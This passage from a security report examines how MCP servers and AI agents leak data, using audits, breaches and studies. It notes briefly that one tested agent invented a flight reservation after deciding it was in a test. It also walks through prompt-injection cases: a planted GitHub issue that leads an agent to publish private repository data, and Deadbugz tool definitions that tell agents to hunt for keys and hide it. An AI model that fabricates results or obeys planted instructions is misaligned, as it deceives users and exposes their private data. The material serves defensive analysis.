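Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and leave a comparison with real company traces to future work. They did match each path to a known kind of incident, such as passwords written into deployment scripts, but only after designing the tasks and by their own judgement. Their controls are more convincing. GPT-5.4 copied nothing in the 81 runs of tasks worded to avoid sensitive data, so its copying depends at least partly on what the user asks for. When the researchers replaced the fake credentials with different ones, it still copied them in 20.4% of runs, compared with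 25.9% before, a difference that could be due to chance. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on the particular strings used, though this doesn't show that the tasks are typical of real use.

MCPHunt's rates for each type of task are more useful than its averages, which range from 11.5% to 41.3%. The averages are the least transferable results because they depend on the mix of tasks. MCPHunt has 12 main tasks for each path, and real offices don't divide their work so evenly. If GPT-5.4's rates carried over, a team that used it mainly to write documentation would see a rate near 2.6%, while one that used it to copy data from internal web pages would see a rate near 66.7%.

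PrivacyPeek is open to the same objection, since every case contains surplus data for the agent to find. Zhang and colleagues removed deceptive cues and pressure from the cases and checked that a narrower route existed, so the agent had a choice. But their minimum for the data a task needs is strict. It excludes anything useful only for confirmation, even though a careful human clerk might also open a second file to check a figure. They say that in a real workplace, the people responsible for the process should set the limit.

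Agents may also behave differently if they notice that a situation is staged. The two institutes tried to keep them from noticing by using realistic names and data, tools modelled on widely used MCP servers, and a language model that played the user. In the June round, agents mentioned being in a test in only one scenario, a flight booking. When the booking site failed to open, one agent concluded that it was in a demonstration and invented the reservation. It's unclear whether such suspicions make agents more or less careful with data.

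Companies that run agents are in a better position to find out, because they have traces of real work. They could search those traces for strings formatted like passwords or keys that a tool returned and the agent later sent elsewhere, much as MCPHunt does with its fake credentials.

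## MCP servers that expose data by mistake: code audits and the Mittwald breach

MCPHunt and PrivacyPeek measured what models do with the data their tools return. An MCP server's own code can also expose data, however careful the model is. A developer may add a line that prints a password while debugging and forget to delete it, or write code that mixes up two customers' requests. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in the code of thousands of servers. Other mistakes became public only because a company had to warn its customers.

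### Following a key through a server's code

TaintDroid marked sensitive data on a phone and tracked it while an app ran. Static taint analysis traces data in a similar way, but from a program's code, without running it. It needs a list of sources, where sensitive data enters the program, and a list of exit points, where data can leave. It then searches for a chain of steps that connects a source to an exit point.

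Take an invented MCP server that tells an agent where a parcel is. The analysis would follow the courier's API key like this:

1. The server reads the key from a settings file and stores it in a variable. The analysis marks the variable as sensitive.
2. The server builds the web address for its request, which includes the key. The address now contains marked data, so the analysis marks it too.
3. The server passes the address to a function that contacts the courier, and the mark goes with it.
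4. If the courier's system doesn't answer, the function writes an error message consisting of "No reply from" and the full address. The message is marked as well.
5. The server returns the message to the agent's host application, which adds it to the model's context window. A returned result is an exit point, so the analysis reports a path.

The key was meant for the courier, not for the company that runs the model. The model may also repeat the address in its answer or copy it into a call to another tool. The developer could easily miss this in testing, because the message appears only when the courier's system is down. Static analysis still finds the path, because it also examines the code for cases that have never occurred.

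Yan and colleagues used this method to audit 10,655 servers. They first converted programs in five languages into a common form that software can search. Their detector then recognised many secrets by their names in the code, such as "password" or "api_key". Names can mislead, especially in AI software, where "token" also means a small unit of text. The detector therefore ignored variables such as "tokens_used", which only counts these units. It also ignored code that reveals only a secret's length.

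### What the audit found

Of the 10,655 servers, 6,657 (62.5%) contained private information, such as keys or contact details. The detector found a feasible leak path in 1,317 servers (12.4% of the total and about a fifth of those with private information). The rate was 19.1% for servers written in Java and 15.4% for those in Python. JavaScript, Go and TypeScript had lower rates, but all were above 10%.

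Credentials, such as passwords and keys, made up 56% of the sensitive items in the servers, and contact information made up another 30%. These shares appear to cover all the sensitive data the servers handled, whether or not it could leak.

The rates also varied between marketplaces, from 8.8% on Glama AI to 18.1% on the Model Context Protocol's own website, so an official listing was no sign of careful code. Developer tools had more flagged servers than any other category because there are so many of them. By Yan and colleagues' own counts, only about 11% of developer tools had a leak path, compared with 21% of collaboration tools, which contradicts their inference that developer tools are more likely to expose data.

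What the detector found matters more than the overall rate. It used six rules, and one server could break several.

| What the rule detects | Servers |
|---|---|
| Passwords, keys or similar secrets written to a log or the screen | 1,110 |
| Personal data, such as email addresses, written to a log or the screen | 628 |
| A secret written directly into the code | 293 |
| Sensitive data reaching a tool result or an outside request | 43 |
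| Reading a sensitive file, such as a file of keys | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file reaching a tool result or an outside request | 10 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise secrets that reach the model through results and error messages, as in the parcel example, but at most 53 servers (0.5%) had a path to a tool result or an outside request. The great majority of the flagged servers wrote secrets to logs. The log usually stays on the user's computer if the server runs there, but the operator of a remote server holds its log and may send it to a company that collects and searches logs.

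Some of the 53 paths may be harmless. In one of the paper's three case studies, a server reads an API key for Brave's search service and includes it in its web requests. Yan and colleagues count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine. But judging by the names in the code, the key goes to Brave, which issued it and needs it to recognise the customer.

To check the detector's accuracy, the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen flagged servers. They confirmed 192 and judged the other eight (4%) to be false alarms. If the same share holds for all 1,317 flagged servers, about 1,260 had a real path by the researchers' definition. The researchers also report no false negatives (leaks the detector missed), but they examined only flagged servers, and a server with a missed leak would be among the others. The detector relies on names, so it could easily miss a secret in a variable with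 an unhelpful name, and the true rate may be higher than 12.4%.

Like the searches of phone apps' code, these audits identify ways data could leak, but they don't establish that any has. The faulty line may be in a debugging mode that nobody turns on or a function that no agent calls.

### Keys stored in plain text

Keys can leak from the files in which users and programs store them, as well as from server code. The security company Trail of Bits described this problem in April 2025 in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*.

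Many MCP servers need a key to another service, such as a map provider or a database, and read it from a settings file on the user's computer. Trail of Bits found that the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the database system Postgres did this, with the keys stored in plain text. On a Mac, file permissions also let every user and program on the machine read the settings file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program.

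Other users typed their keys into the chat for the model to pass to the server. The key then became part of the conversation, which the host application often saved to disk. Trail of Bits found that the coding programs Cursor and Windsurf stored these conversations in files that anyone on the machine could read. A server for the design program Figma accepted the key through the chat and then saved it in a readable file.

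These files are dangerous because other software can read them. Malicious programs look for keys in predictable places, and automatic backups may copy a settings file to a cloud service. The keys often stay valid for a long time, so a copy in an old backup may still give access to the account.

Windows and macOS have for years offered programs an encrypted store for passwords and keys. Trail of Bits recommends that developers use it even when only the owner can read the file. It also recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens that permit only a few actions, though not every service issues them. SD Times reports that in a survey by Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, 40% of MCP servers used API keys and 32% used more advanced logins. Trail of Bits gives examples but does not estimate how common the problem is, and the developers may have changed these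 products since.

### The Mittwald breach

The German company Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies that manage them for their own clients. Its MCP server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. In autumn 2026, an attacker used a flaw in this server to get into customers' accounts.

The company's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on November 7. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) and *Mittwald* (KIberblick, 2026), an article published on a German site for IT professionals, both reproduce it. The KIberblick article also covers the following week.

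| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 21 | The attacker tested the flaw in the MCP server for the first time. |
| From October 23 | The attacker opened test accounts and moved around the platform like an ordinary customer. |
| October 27 | The attacker registered another account and used the flaw a few minutes later. |
| November 4 | Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, locked the attacker's first account and switched off the MCP server. |
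| November 5 | Mittwald blocked projects with traces of the attacker, closed mStudio and remote access to customer projects, and brought in outside investigators. |
| November 6 | Mittwald finished examining 56 compromised projects. Repeated scans found no others. |
| November 7 | Mittwald reopened mStudio and remote access. |
| Night before November 12 | The attackers returned and used a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald took the site offline and closed customer access again. |
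| November 13 | Mittwald restored access and its website. The MCP server stayed offline. |

The attacker tested the flaw for six days, then had access for eight days before anyone noticed. According to Mittwald, the attacker disguised the preparations as normal customer activity.

The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server, but got no passwords. A service issues a session token after someone logs in, so they don't have to log in again for every click. Someone who steals the token doesn't need the password. David explains that a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't stop them either, because the customer completed it before the service issued the token.

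Each stolen token gave the attacker all the customer's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could reach. *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, reports signs that the attacker had accessed files, databases or mailboxes in some projects. Mittwald contacted the affected customers individually and had found no customer data published online.

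Mittwald cancelled all the tokens, but that couldn't undo what the attacker had already done with them. Website files often contain passwords for databases, mail accounts and outside services, and these passwords still worked. The company therefore told everyone who had used the MCP server after October 27 to assume that the attacker had been in their account, replace those passwords, and look for remote-access users they hadn't created. It also gave agencies text for warning their clients.

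The second attack did less damage, as far as Mittwald could tell. Nobody took over or altered its website, and the company found no sign that anyone had accessed its internal systems. Customers' websites and mailboxes continued to work. This attack didn't involve the MCP server, which had been offline for a week.

### What Mittwald showed and what it supposed

The dates, the theft of the tokens and the number of compromised projects come from Mittwald's own account of its investigation, which it conducted with help from outside experts. But the company had little reason to exaggerate the breach.

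Mittwald's statement about the attacker's methods has much weaker support. Meyer believed that the attacker had used AI tools because the logs showed "only seconds" between some steps that would have taken a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that Mittwald gave no other evidence. The attacker may well have used AI, but speed alone can't establish it, because ordinary scripts also work faster than people and attackers used them long before language models existed. Martin asked Mittwald how it had told AI from scripts and got no immediate answer. KIberblick later wrote that Mittwald had been unable to distinguish them, which goes further than Martin's report.

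As of November 13, Mittwald had not explained the flaw or published the detailed report it had promised for that week. It was still unclear whether the mistake was in the company's own code or in a software library that other MCP servers also use. Other operators need to know which, because a flaw in a shared library could affect them too.

The MCP server was an ordinary web service with a flaw, so the attacker didn't need to trick a model. Nothing in the published account suggests that a customer's AI assistant did anything wrong. A customer could still have lost a token even if their assistant followed every instruction.

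### Asana: other companies' projects

Data can also reach the wrong people without an attacker. Asana, which makes software that companies use to plan and track work, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could ask a chatbot about their projects. On June 4, the company discovered a bug that could have shown users data from other organisations.

According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), the exposed data could have included projects, teams and tasks, limited to what the MCP user was permitted to see. The bug had apparently been there since the release, so the exposure would have lasted nearly five weeks. It affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

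Asana took the server offline as soon as it found the bug, but didn't notify customers until June 16. In the meantime, it wrote on its status page only that the server was "undergoing maintenance", according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server was running again on June 17, and customers had to reconnect to it manually.

There was no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or seen another company's data, but a user might not have recognised such data. If a chatbot's summary of overdue tasks includes two from another company, the user may assume they are a colleague's or that the model made them up. Asana offered customers logs to help them check. It also asked them to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

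### The TypeScript SDK: replies to the wrong client

Asana's bug was in one company's code, but a fault in a shared library can put the same mistake into many servers. On October 20, 2026, the Model Context Protocol project published warnings about five flaws in its official TypeScript SDK, which developers use to build MCP clients and servers. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes the flaws, which affect connections over the web but not servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate with the host directly.

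| Flaw | Severity | Is updating the SDK enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A reply meant for one client could go to another | High | No, the developer must change the server's code |
| Servers accepted tokens issued for a different service | Medium | No, the developer must switch on a new check |
| A single request could use up the server's memory | High | No, the developer must set limits |
| Clients could forward keys and request contents to another website after a redirect | Medium | Yes |
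| The SDK did not tie certain experimental tasks to the session they belonged to | High | Yes |

The memory flaw can crash a server but doesn't expose data. The misdirected replies are the most serious problem for privacy, and they can happen without an attacker. Each client numbers its requests from zero, and the number shows which reply belongs to which request, so different clients often use the same numbers. This is harmless if the server handles each client separately. But some developers created a single connection object when the server started and used it for every client, so the SDK could confuse two requests with the same number.

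Suppose two companies use the same accounting server. An agent at one company requests its unpaid invoices, and an agent at the other requests its tax dates. If both requests are numbered 3, the second company's agent could receive the first company's invoices.

Developers who made this mistake had often followed the instructions. The examples for four of the project's own add-on packages used the faulty arrangement, so anyone who copied them probably copied the flaw too.

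The project chose different defaults for the fixes. The updated SDK refuses to share a connection object between clients, so a faulty server stops working until its developer repairs it, which is inconvenient but makes the problem impossible to overlook. The new token check is off by default, so a server can run the latest version and still accept tokens meant for another service, and a developer who only installs updates would have no reason to notice.

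KIberblick does not give the number of affected servers and reports no case in which data reached the wrong client. The project published its warnings one day before the attacker first tested Mittwald's server, but the timing is not evidence that the two events are connected.

Yan and colleagues' audit would probably have missed both Asana's bug and the misdirected replies. Its rules look for passwords, personal data and sensitive files that reach a log, a tool result or an outside request. A list of tasks is an ordinary result, and the code that returns it looks the same whichever company receives it. To find this kind of fault, a tester has to connect to the server as two customers at once and check whether either receives the other's data.

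### Why one server with many tokens concentrates the harm

A remote MCP server often holds a token for each of its users, so a flaw in it can expose many accounts at once, whereas a thief who wants tokens stored in plain-text settings files has to get into each computer separately.

Suppose 1,000 people use the same tool, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks into any given copy of it. If everyone runs a copy on their own computer, about ten people lose a token in a typical year. If they all use one remote server, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 lose a token and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average is ten a year in both cases, but with the remote server the losses happen all at once.

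The chances of a breach are unlikely to be equal in practice. A company with a security team can protect a server better than most people protect a laptop, but an attacker has reason to put far more effort into stealing 1,000 tokens than one. It's hard to say which effect is stronger, and it probably varies by operator.

Many of Mittwald's customers are agencies, so one token could give access to the websites of all the clients whose projects an agency managed. KIberblick advises people who use similar connections to check whether they can limit the token to certain projects or to read-only access.

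Companies that host MCP servers for other developers concentrate the risk further. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a flaw in a popular hosting service that gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and put many customers' keys at risk. The service fixed the flaw quickly after the report. A user could have checked a server's developer carefully and still have been exposed, because the flaw was in a hosting company they may not have known about.

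Central storage makes it easier to respond to a leak. Mittwald could switch off one server and cancel every token at once, and Asana could fix its bug for all customers with a single change. When keys are stored in settings files on thousands of separate computers, each owner has to find out about the problem and replace the key. But an operator can cancel stolen tokens only after noticing the theft, which took Mittwald eight days.

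## Tools and planted text made to steal data: postmark-mcp and the GitHub connector

The servers run by Mittwald and Asana contained mistakes but were not built to steal data. Other tools contain code that their publisher added to steal it. A tool without such code can also be used for theft if the agent reads text planted by an outsider and follows it. Security companies disclosed an example of each kind of theft in 2025. The first was an email tool called postmark-mcp, and the second was a demonstration using the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

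### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automatic emails such as receipts and password resets. It had written an MCP server that let agents send email through a Postmark account, and the code was public on GitHub. Many people get their MCP servers from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server there, but somebody else did.

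According to The Hacker News, a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm on September 15, 2025. The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, found that the developer had copied Postmark's code and kept its name. The developer appeared to use a real name and had a record of ordinary projects. By Koi's count, the first 15 versions did only what they were supposed to do.

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, released on September 17, added one line of code that blind-copied the developer's own address on every email the tool sent.

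According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi's scanning software flagged the change, and the company published its findings on September 25. Koi contacted the developer and got no answer, but the developer deleted the package from npm soon afterwards. The next day, OSV's public database of malicious software listed the package as harmful from version 1.0.16 on (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). ReversingLabs' record *postmark-mcp* also classifies version 1.0.18 as malware, so the developer released at least one more harmful version. Deleting the package prevented new installations, but installed copies kept working and sending out emails.

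Postmark said it was not involved with the package and that its service was unaffected. It advised anyone who had used the package to remove it, check their email logs, and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

All the clean versions of postmark-mcp came out within about two days, which doesn't fit Koi's account that people had relied on the tool for months before it became malicious. Users more likely trusted the package because it had Postmark's name and worked.

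The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643, which includes the clean versions. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use and counted each as one organisation, which gives 300. Assuming that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. Koi presents this estimate as guesswork. npm's figures also include downloads by automated systems that may never run the package. Koi sells software that blocks such packages, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim or counted any emails that the developer had received.

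### Why users saw nothing

Suppose an agent uses postmark-mcp to email an invoice to a customer. The model fills in the customer's address, a subject and the text. The host application may show these fields to the user, who approves them because they are correct. After approval, the server's code adds the extra recipient as a blind copy and passes the message to Postmark, which delivers both copies. The server reports success, and the model tells the user the invoice was sent. The customer can't see the extra recipient either, because blind-copied addresses are hidden.

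Most of the methods in earlier sections would have missed the extra address. MCPHunt's program searches the arguments of tool calls, and the arguments here were harmless. Anyone monitoring the server's network traffic would have seen it contact Postmark, as it should. The address was visible in the package's code, in the contents of the request to Postmark, and in the records of sent email, which is why both companies told users to check their logs.

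The theft also stayed within the permissions that users had granted. The server needed a token for the user's Postmark account, and a token that allows sending email normally allows any choice of recipients, so the developer could add one without breaking into anything. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the copies if the email service had enforced it. Enforcing the list in the server's own code would have been useless, since the developer controlled that code. But a company that writes to new customers every day would find such a list hard to maintain.

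### What fixing a version would have prevented

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes setting up MCP servers to always run the latest version as common practice, and notes that postmark-mcp users who did this began leaking email without knowing it. Users can instead fix the version by naming it in the settings, so that the computer keeps using it until someone changes the number.

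A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have been safe. But clean versions were the latest release for only two days, while harmful versions were available for about a week. Anyone who first installed the package during that week and then pinned it would have been locked to a harmful version. The published download figures aren't broken down by version, so it's unclear how many people this precaution could have helped.

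Pinning a version also stops the user from receiving fixes automatically. A developer who pinned the MCP project's TypeScript SDK would have missed the security fixes of October 2026. Pinning also doesn't protect users of remote servers, whose operators can change the code at any time without the user installing anything.

Checking the publisher would have protected more people, since Postmark's documentation did not list an npm package. That check is harder when a company offers no server of its own. When *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* appeared, Slack had no official MCP server, but the main Python package registry contained two unofficial ones with almost identical names. The paper also warns that a listing in the official MCP registry doesn't mean anyone has vetted the server.

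### Tools that change after people trust them

Most changes to a tool are harmless, which makes the harmful ones hard to notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, their packages or the web address of their remote service. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. The most common silent change was a rewritten description.

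More importantly for leaks, 370 servers had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping their name. An agent that follows such a move sends its data to the new host, and the protocol doesn't notify the user. Kraishan believes most were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent can tell a routine move from a takeover.

The 51.1% figure excludes servers that have published only one version. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found a similar pattern. About three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed their entry, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. In a typical 30-day period, 11.9% of entries changed.

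Both studies observed only registry entries, which don't include the tools' definitions (their names, descriptions and schemas). A change like the one in postmark-mcp would have appeared in the registry as, at most, a new version number.

A server can also change its tool definitions without releasing a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a disclosure that Pillar Security published on August 12, describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After a few ordinary calls, it began returning new definitions that contained instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have seen only the harmless definitions.

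A GitHub account tried to spread this server by opening 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) within 74 minutes on August 10. Most would have added the server to the settings of an AI or programming project. When Pillar checked, the projects had closed 19 of the requests and had not accepted any through GitHub's usual process. Fogel confirmed that the server behaved as described but does not report any stolen data, so Deadbugz is evidence only of an attempted theft.

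Servers that openly carry such instructions seem to be rare. Kraishan's software searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The search relied on known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions, and it couldn't examine servers whose code wasn't public. (Attackers have also put harmful instructions into skills, which agents read in much the same way.)

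Fogel recommends that host applications save a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. This would catch a server like the one in Deadbugz, but it would not have caught postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so the definition the model received stayed the same.

Another approach is to check what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a system that records a tool's answers to sample requests when the user first approves the tool, and later repeats the requests to compare the answers. In a simulation of tools that turn bad after approval, the system reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It was less reliable with real changes, refusing three of seven, partly because it had too few recorded answers for some tools. It would probably also have missed postmark-mcp,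 because the clean and harmful versions would both report only that the email had been sent.

### The GitHub demonstration: honest tools and planted text

The second case involved a legitimate tool. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) showed how an outsider could use GitHub's own MCP server to obtain someone's private data.

Programmers keep each project on GitHub in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers created a demonstration user with one public repository, which contained a simple game, and several private ones. The rest went as follows:

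1. Someone posing as an outsider posted an issue in the public repository. Its text contained instructions meant for an AI agent.
2. The user asked an agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent was Claude 4 Opus, a recent model at the time, running in the Claude Desktop program.
3. The agent read the planted text through the GitHub server and treated it as part of its task.
4. It opened the user's private repositories, which the user's token allowed it to do.
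5. It wrote what it had found into a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The published details included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary. These details were all invented, and Invariant reported no real attacks of this kind.

Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent before it published anything. Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. That is understandable, because an agent working through a list of issues may make dozens of calls, nearly all of them harmless.

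Invariant called this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also explained that the server's code had no flaw. Each tool worked as intended, and the problem arose when the model combined them. A code audit like Yan and colleagues' would therefore not have found it, and GitHub could not fix it by changing the server alone.

### The three conditions

A few weeks later, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued that an agent is at risk of having data stolen this way whenever three conditions are all present. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a study by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), counted how many servers have tools that create each condition.

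| Condition | In the GitHub demonstration | Servers with such a tool, out of 1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read private data | Private repositories | 155 (11.4%) |
| The agent reads text that outsiders can write | Issues in a public repository | 128 (9.4%) |
| The agent can send data out | A public pull request | 96 (7.1%) |

This kind of theft works only if the agent reads outside text where the thief can plant instructions, has access to private data, and can send that data out. postmark-mcp did not need outside text, because the thief had written the tool.

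The agent in the appointment example meets all three conditions if its email tool can also read the inbox. The calendar contains private data, anyone can send the user an email, and the agent can reply. A mailbox tool can meet the conditions by itself. The third condition is easy to overlook because almost any internet connection can carry data out, including a request to load a picture.

Willison writes that companies usually fix such problems quickly in their own products by blocking the route data takes out. They can't do the same for someone who combines tools from different makers, which MCP makes easy.

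### How many servers meet the conditions

Zhao and colleagues collected their 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools, from two marketplaces and a public list. A language model read the tool descriptions and people checked its judgements, which left 5,666 tools that might provide one of the three capabilities. The researchers then ran these tools in a real agent program, using fake secrets where they could, and confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all those collected, on 370 servers.

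The paper describes those 370 servers, 27.2% of the sample, as enabling the attack, but only two of them had all three capabilities, and the rest had one or two. The counts may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required hard-to-obtain credentials for outside services, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably.

The figure of two servers understates the risk for someone who uses several. By the paper's counts, ten servers picked at random from the 1,360 have about a 20% chance of together providing all three capabilities. For five servers, the chance is about 4%. Many users want their files, the web and email in the same agent, so the servers they choose probably provide all three more often than a random selection would.

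Later counts cover only some of the conditions. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 widely used servers and found that 132 of the tools it examined (92.3%) passed outside data to the model without cleaning it. Pynt, a security company, analyzed 281 servers and found that 72% had sensitive capabilities, 13% accepted text from untrusted sources, and 9% fell into both groups, according to VentureBeat. Pynt's figures can't be compared directly with those of Zhao and colleagues because its "sensitive capabilities" include running code and making privileged requests to other services, a much broader category than reading private data.

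### Do the conditions always lead to a theft?

Meeting all three conditions makes a theft possible, but the model still has to follow the planted text. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten combinations of three tools, nine of which included tools from different servers. They let the agent act without asking for confirmation and tried each combination ten times. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and the most successful leaked it eight times. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The combination that never leaked was made up of largely unrelated tools, including one for naming music collections.

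How often data leaked also depended heavily on the model. The researchers tested one common combination of tools in five agent programs, with 75 attempts for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data 53 times, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The two models, both from 2025, did well, which suggests that training can make this kind of theft much harder. But the researchers used a small set of prepared texts and did not adapt them to each model. A real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Willison makes a similar argument about products that claim to block 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failure in web security.

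### What GitHub and Invariant proposed

Each of the main defences for the GitHub server weakens one of the three conditions. Invariant proposed limiting the agent's access to private data with a rule that lets it use only one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent could not have moved from the public game's repository to the private ones. It would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another when a programmer asks it to. Invariant offers software that enforces such rules, so it had an interest in recommending them.

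GitHub (2025) first addressed outgoing data, announcing in August 2025 that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys, to stop agents from publishing them. The scan is free for all users and covers the most damaging kind of leak. But it would probably not have caught the details leaked in Invariant's demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because they have no distinctive format that software can recognise, as keys do.

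In December, GitHub (2025) announced an optional lockdown mode and said that the server would now, by default, clean the content it returned. GitHub says that in lockdown mode, the server shows an agent issues and comments in public repositories only if they come from people who are allowed to change the project's code. This would keep an outsider's planted issue from reaching the model, but it would also block ordinary users' bug reports. The mode suits a team that uses its public repository mainly for its own work, while a volunteer who wants an agent to sort through bug reports from strangers would have to leave it off.

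## Permissions in MCP: logins, approvals and flow rules

Users of postmark-mcp had allowed the tool to send email, and the user in the GitHub demonstration had allowed the agent to read private repositories. Neither theft required any further access. Whether a permission prevents a leak depends on what it controls, and MCP users can combine three kinds of permission. A login determines which accounts and functions a tool can reach. An approval lets the user accept or refuse a single tool call. A flow rule limits where data from one tool may go next.

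Suppose an agent has a bank tool, a mail tool and a weather tool, each on a different company's server. A user moving house asks the agent to check that the deposit has left their account, email the landlord the amount, and find out whether it will rain in Leeds on Saturday. The bank tool returns a month of payments, including some to a debt adviser and a fertility clinic. The table shows five possible leaks and what each kind of permission would do about them.

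| Possible leak | Login | Approval of each call | Flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather company sends its own request to the bank server | Stops it | Doesn't apply, because the agent makes no call | Doesn't apply |
| The model pastes the whole month of payments into the email to the landlord | Lets it through | Stops it if the user reads the text | Stops it |
| A planted email makes the agent send the payments to a stranger | Lets it through | Stops it if the user notices the recipient | Stops it |
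| The model adds the user's new address to the weather query | Lets it through | Stops it if the user reads the query | Stops it only if the rule covers addresses |
| The mail server secretly copies every email to its operator | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through for any email the rule allows |

### What a login controls

MCP uses OAuth, the login standard that gives an app a token instead of the user's password. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) page, connecting the agent to the bank server would work like this:

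1. The agent's client sends a request without a token. The bank server refuses it and points to a description of its login. It should also name the scopes the request needs.
2. The client finds the authorization server, which issues tokens for the bank server. The bank or another company may run it.
3. The client opens the login page in the user's browser and specifies that it wants a token for the bank server.
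4. The user logs in and agrees to the scopes. The authorization server returns a code, which the client exchanges for a token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the bank server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server.

A scope for reading payments would let the agent check the deposit but not transfer money. If the user later asks for a transfer, the bank server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client then has the user log in again and requests the old scopes together with the new one. A token can therefore start with few rights and gain more when a task needs them.

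Some tokens carry far too many permissions from the start. If a server refuses a request without naming the scopes required, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance, a general-purpose client usually can't judge which scopes it needs, so the user and the authorization server are left to decide. The list should contain only the scopes that basic functions require, but the guidance also describes servers that list every scope. Anyone who steals a token with all these scopes gets every permission it carries, as happened with the session tokens stolen from Mittwald.

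Even a narrow scope for sending email doesn't limit what the email contains or who receives it. Once a bank's data is in the context window, the bank's login has no further effect on it.

MCP doesn't require a login, and the specification only recommends that remote servers with one follow its OAuth rules. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the host should not follow these rules. They take their credentials from the local environment, where Trail of Bits found keys in plain text.

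### What the July 2026 revision changed

The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP added several checks to the login. Tabata explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that access through MCP may involve several systems and organisations, so it matters which of them checks what.

A new check verifies which authorization server issued a login code. A client may deal with dozens of these servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into sending it a code issued by another, such as a bank's. The client must now record the issuer's name before it opens the browser and compare it with the name in the reply. However, authorization servers are only recommended, not required, to include their name. If a server omits its name and has never announced that it would send it, the client may proceed without the check. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

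The client also needs an ID before it can log anyone in. Many clients have obtained one through dynamic client registration, signing themselves up automatically with each authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this method as deprecated, and the project can't remove it for at least a year. In the replacement, the ID is a web address where the client's developer publishes a description of the client. The revised protocol also forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

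Servers may now ask the user a question only while handling a request from the client. Earlier versions merely recommended this, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. A weather server can still ask for the user's address during a weather query, but not at other times.

The removal of sessions is the change with the widest effect. Under the old version, a server could use a session ID to recognise that several requests belonged together. Servers now use handles, which are identifiers that the model passes back. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that this makes developers, rather than the protocol, responsible for enforcement. An attacker could use planted text to obtain a handle from the conversation and then act on another user's data.

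This risk is real, but the title overstates it. A server that uses logins must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and it should check that the handle belongs to the user whose token came with the request. With that check, a stolen handle is useless without the token. On a server without logins, only the handle separates one user's data from another's, so anyone who has it can use it.

| Party | What it must do | What it only should do |
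|---|---|---|
| Client | Specify which server the token is for, check the issuer's name if the reply includes one, and keep each issuer's credentials separate | Request only the scopes it needs |
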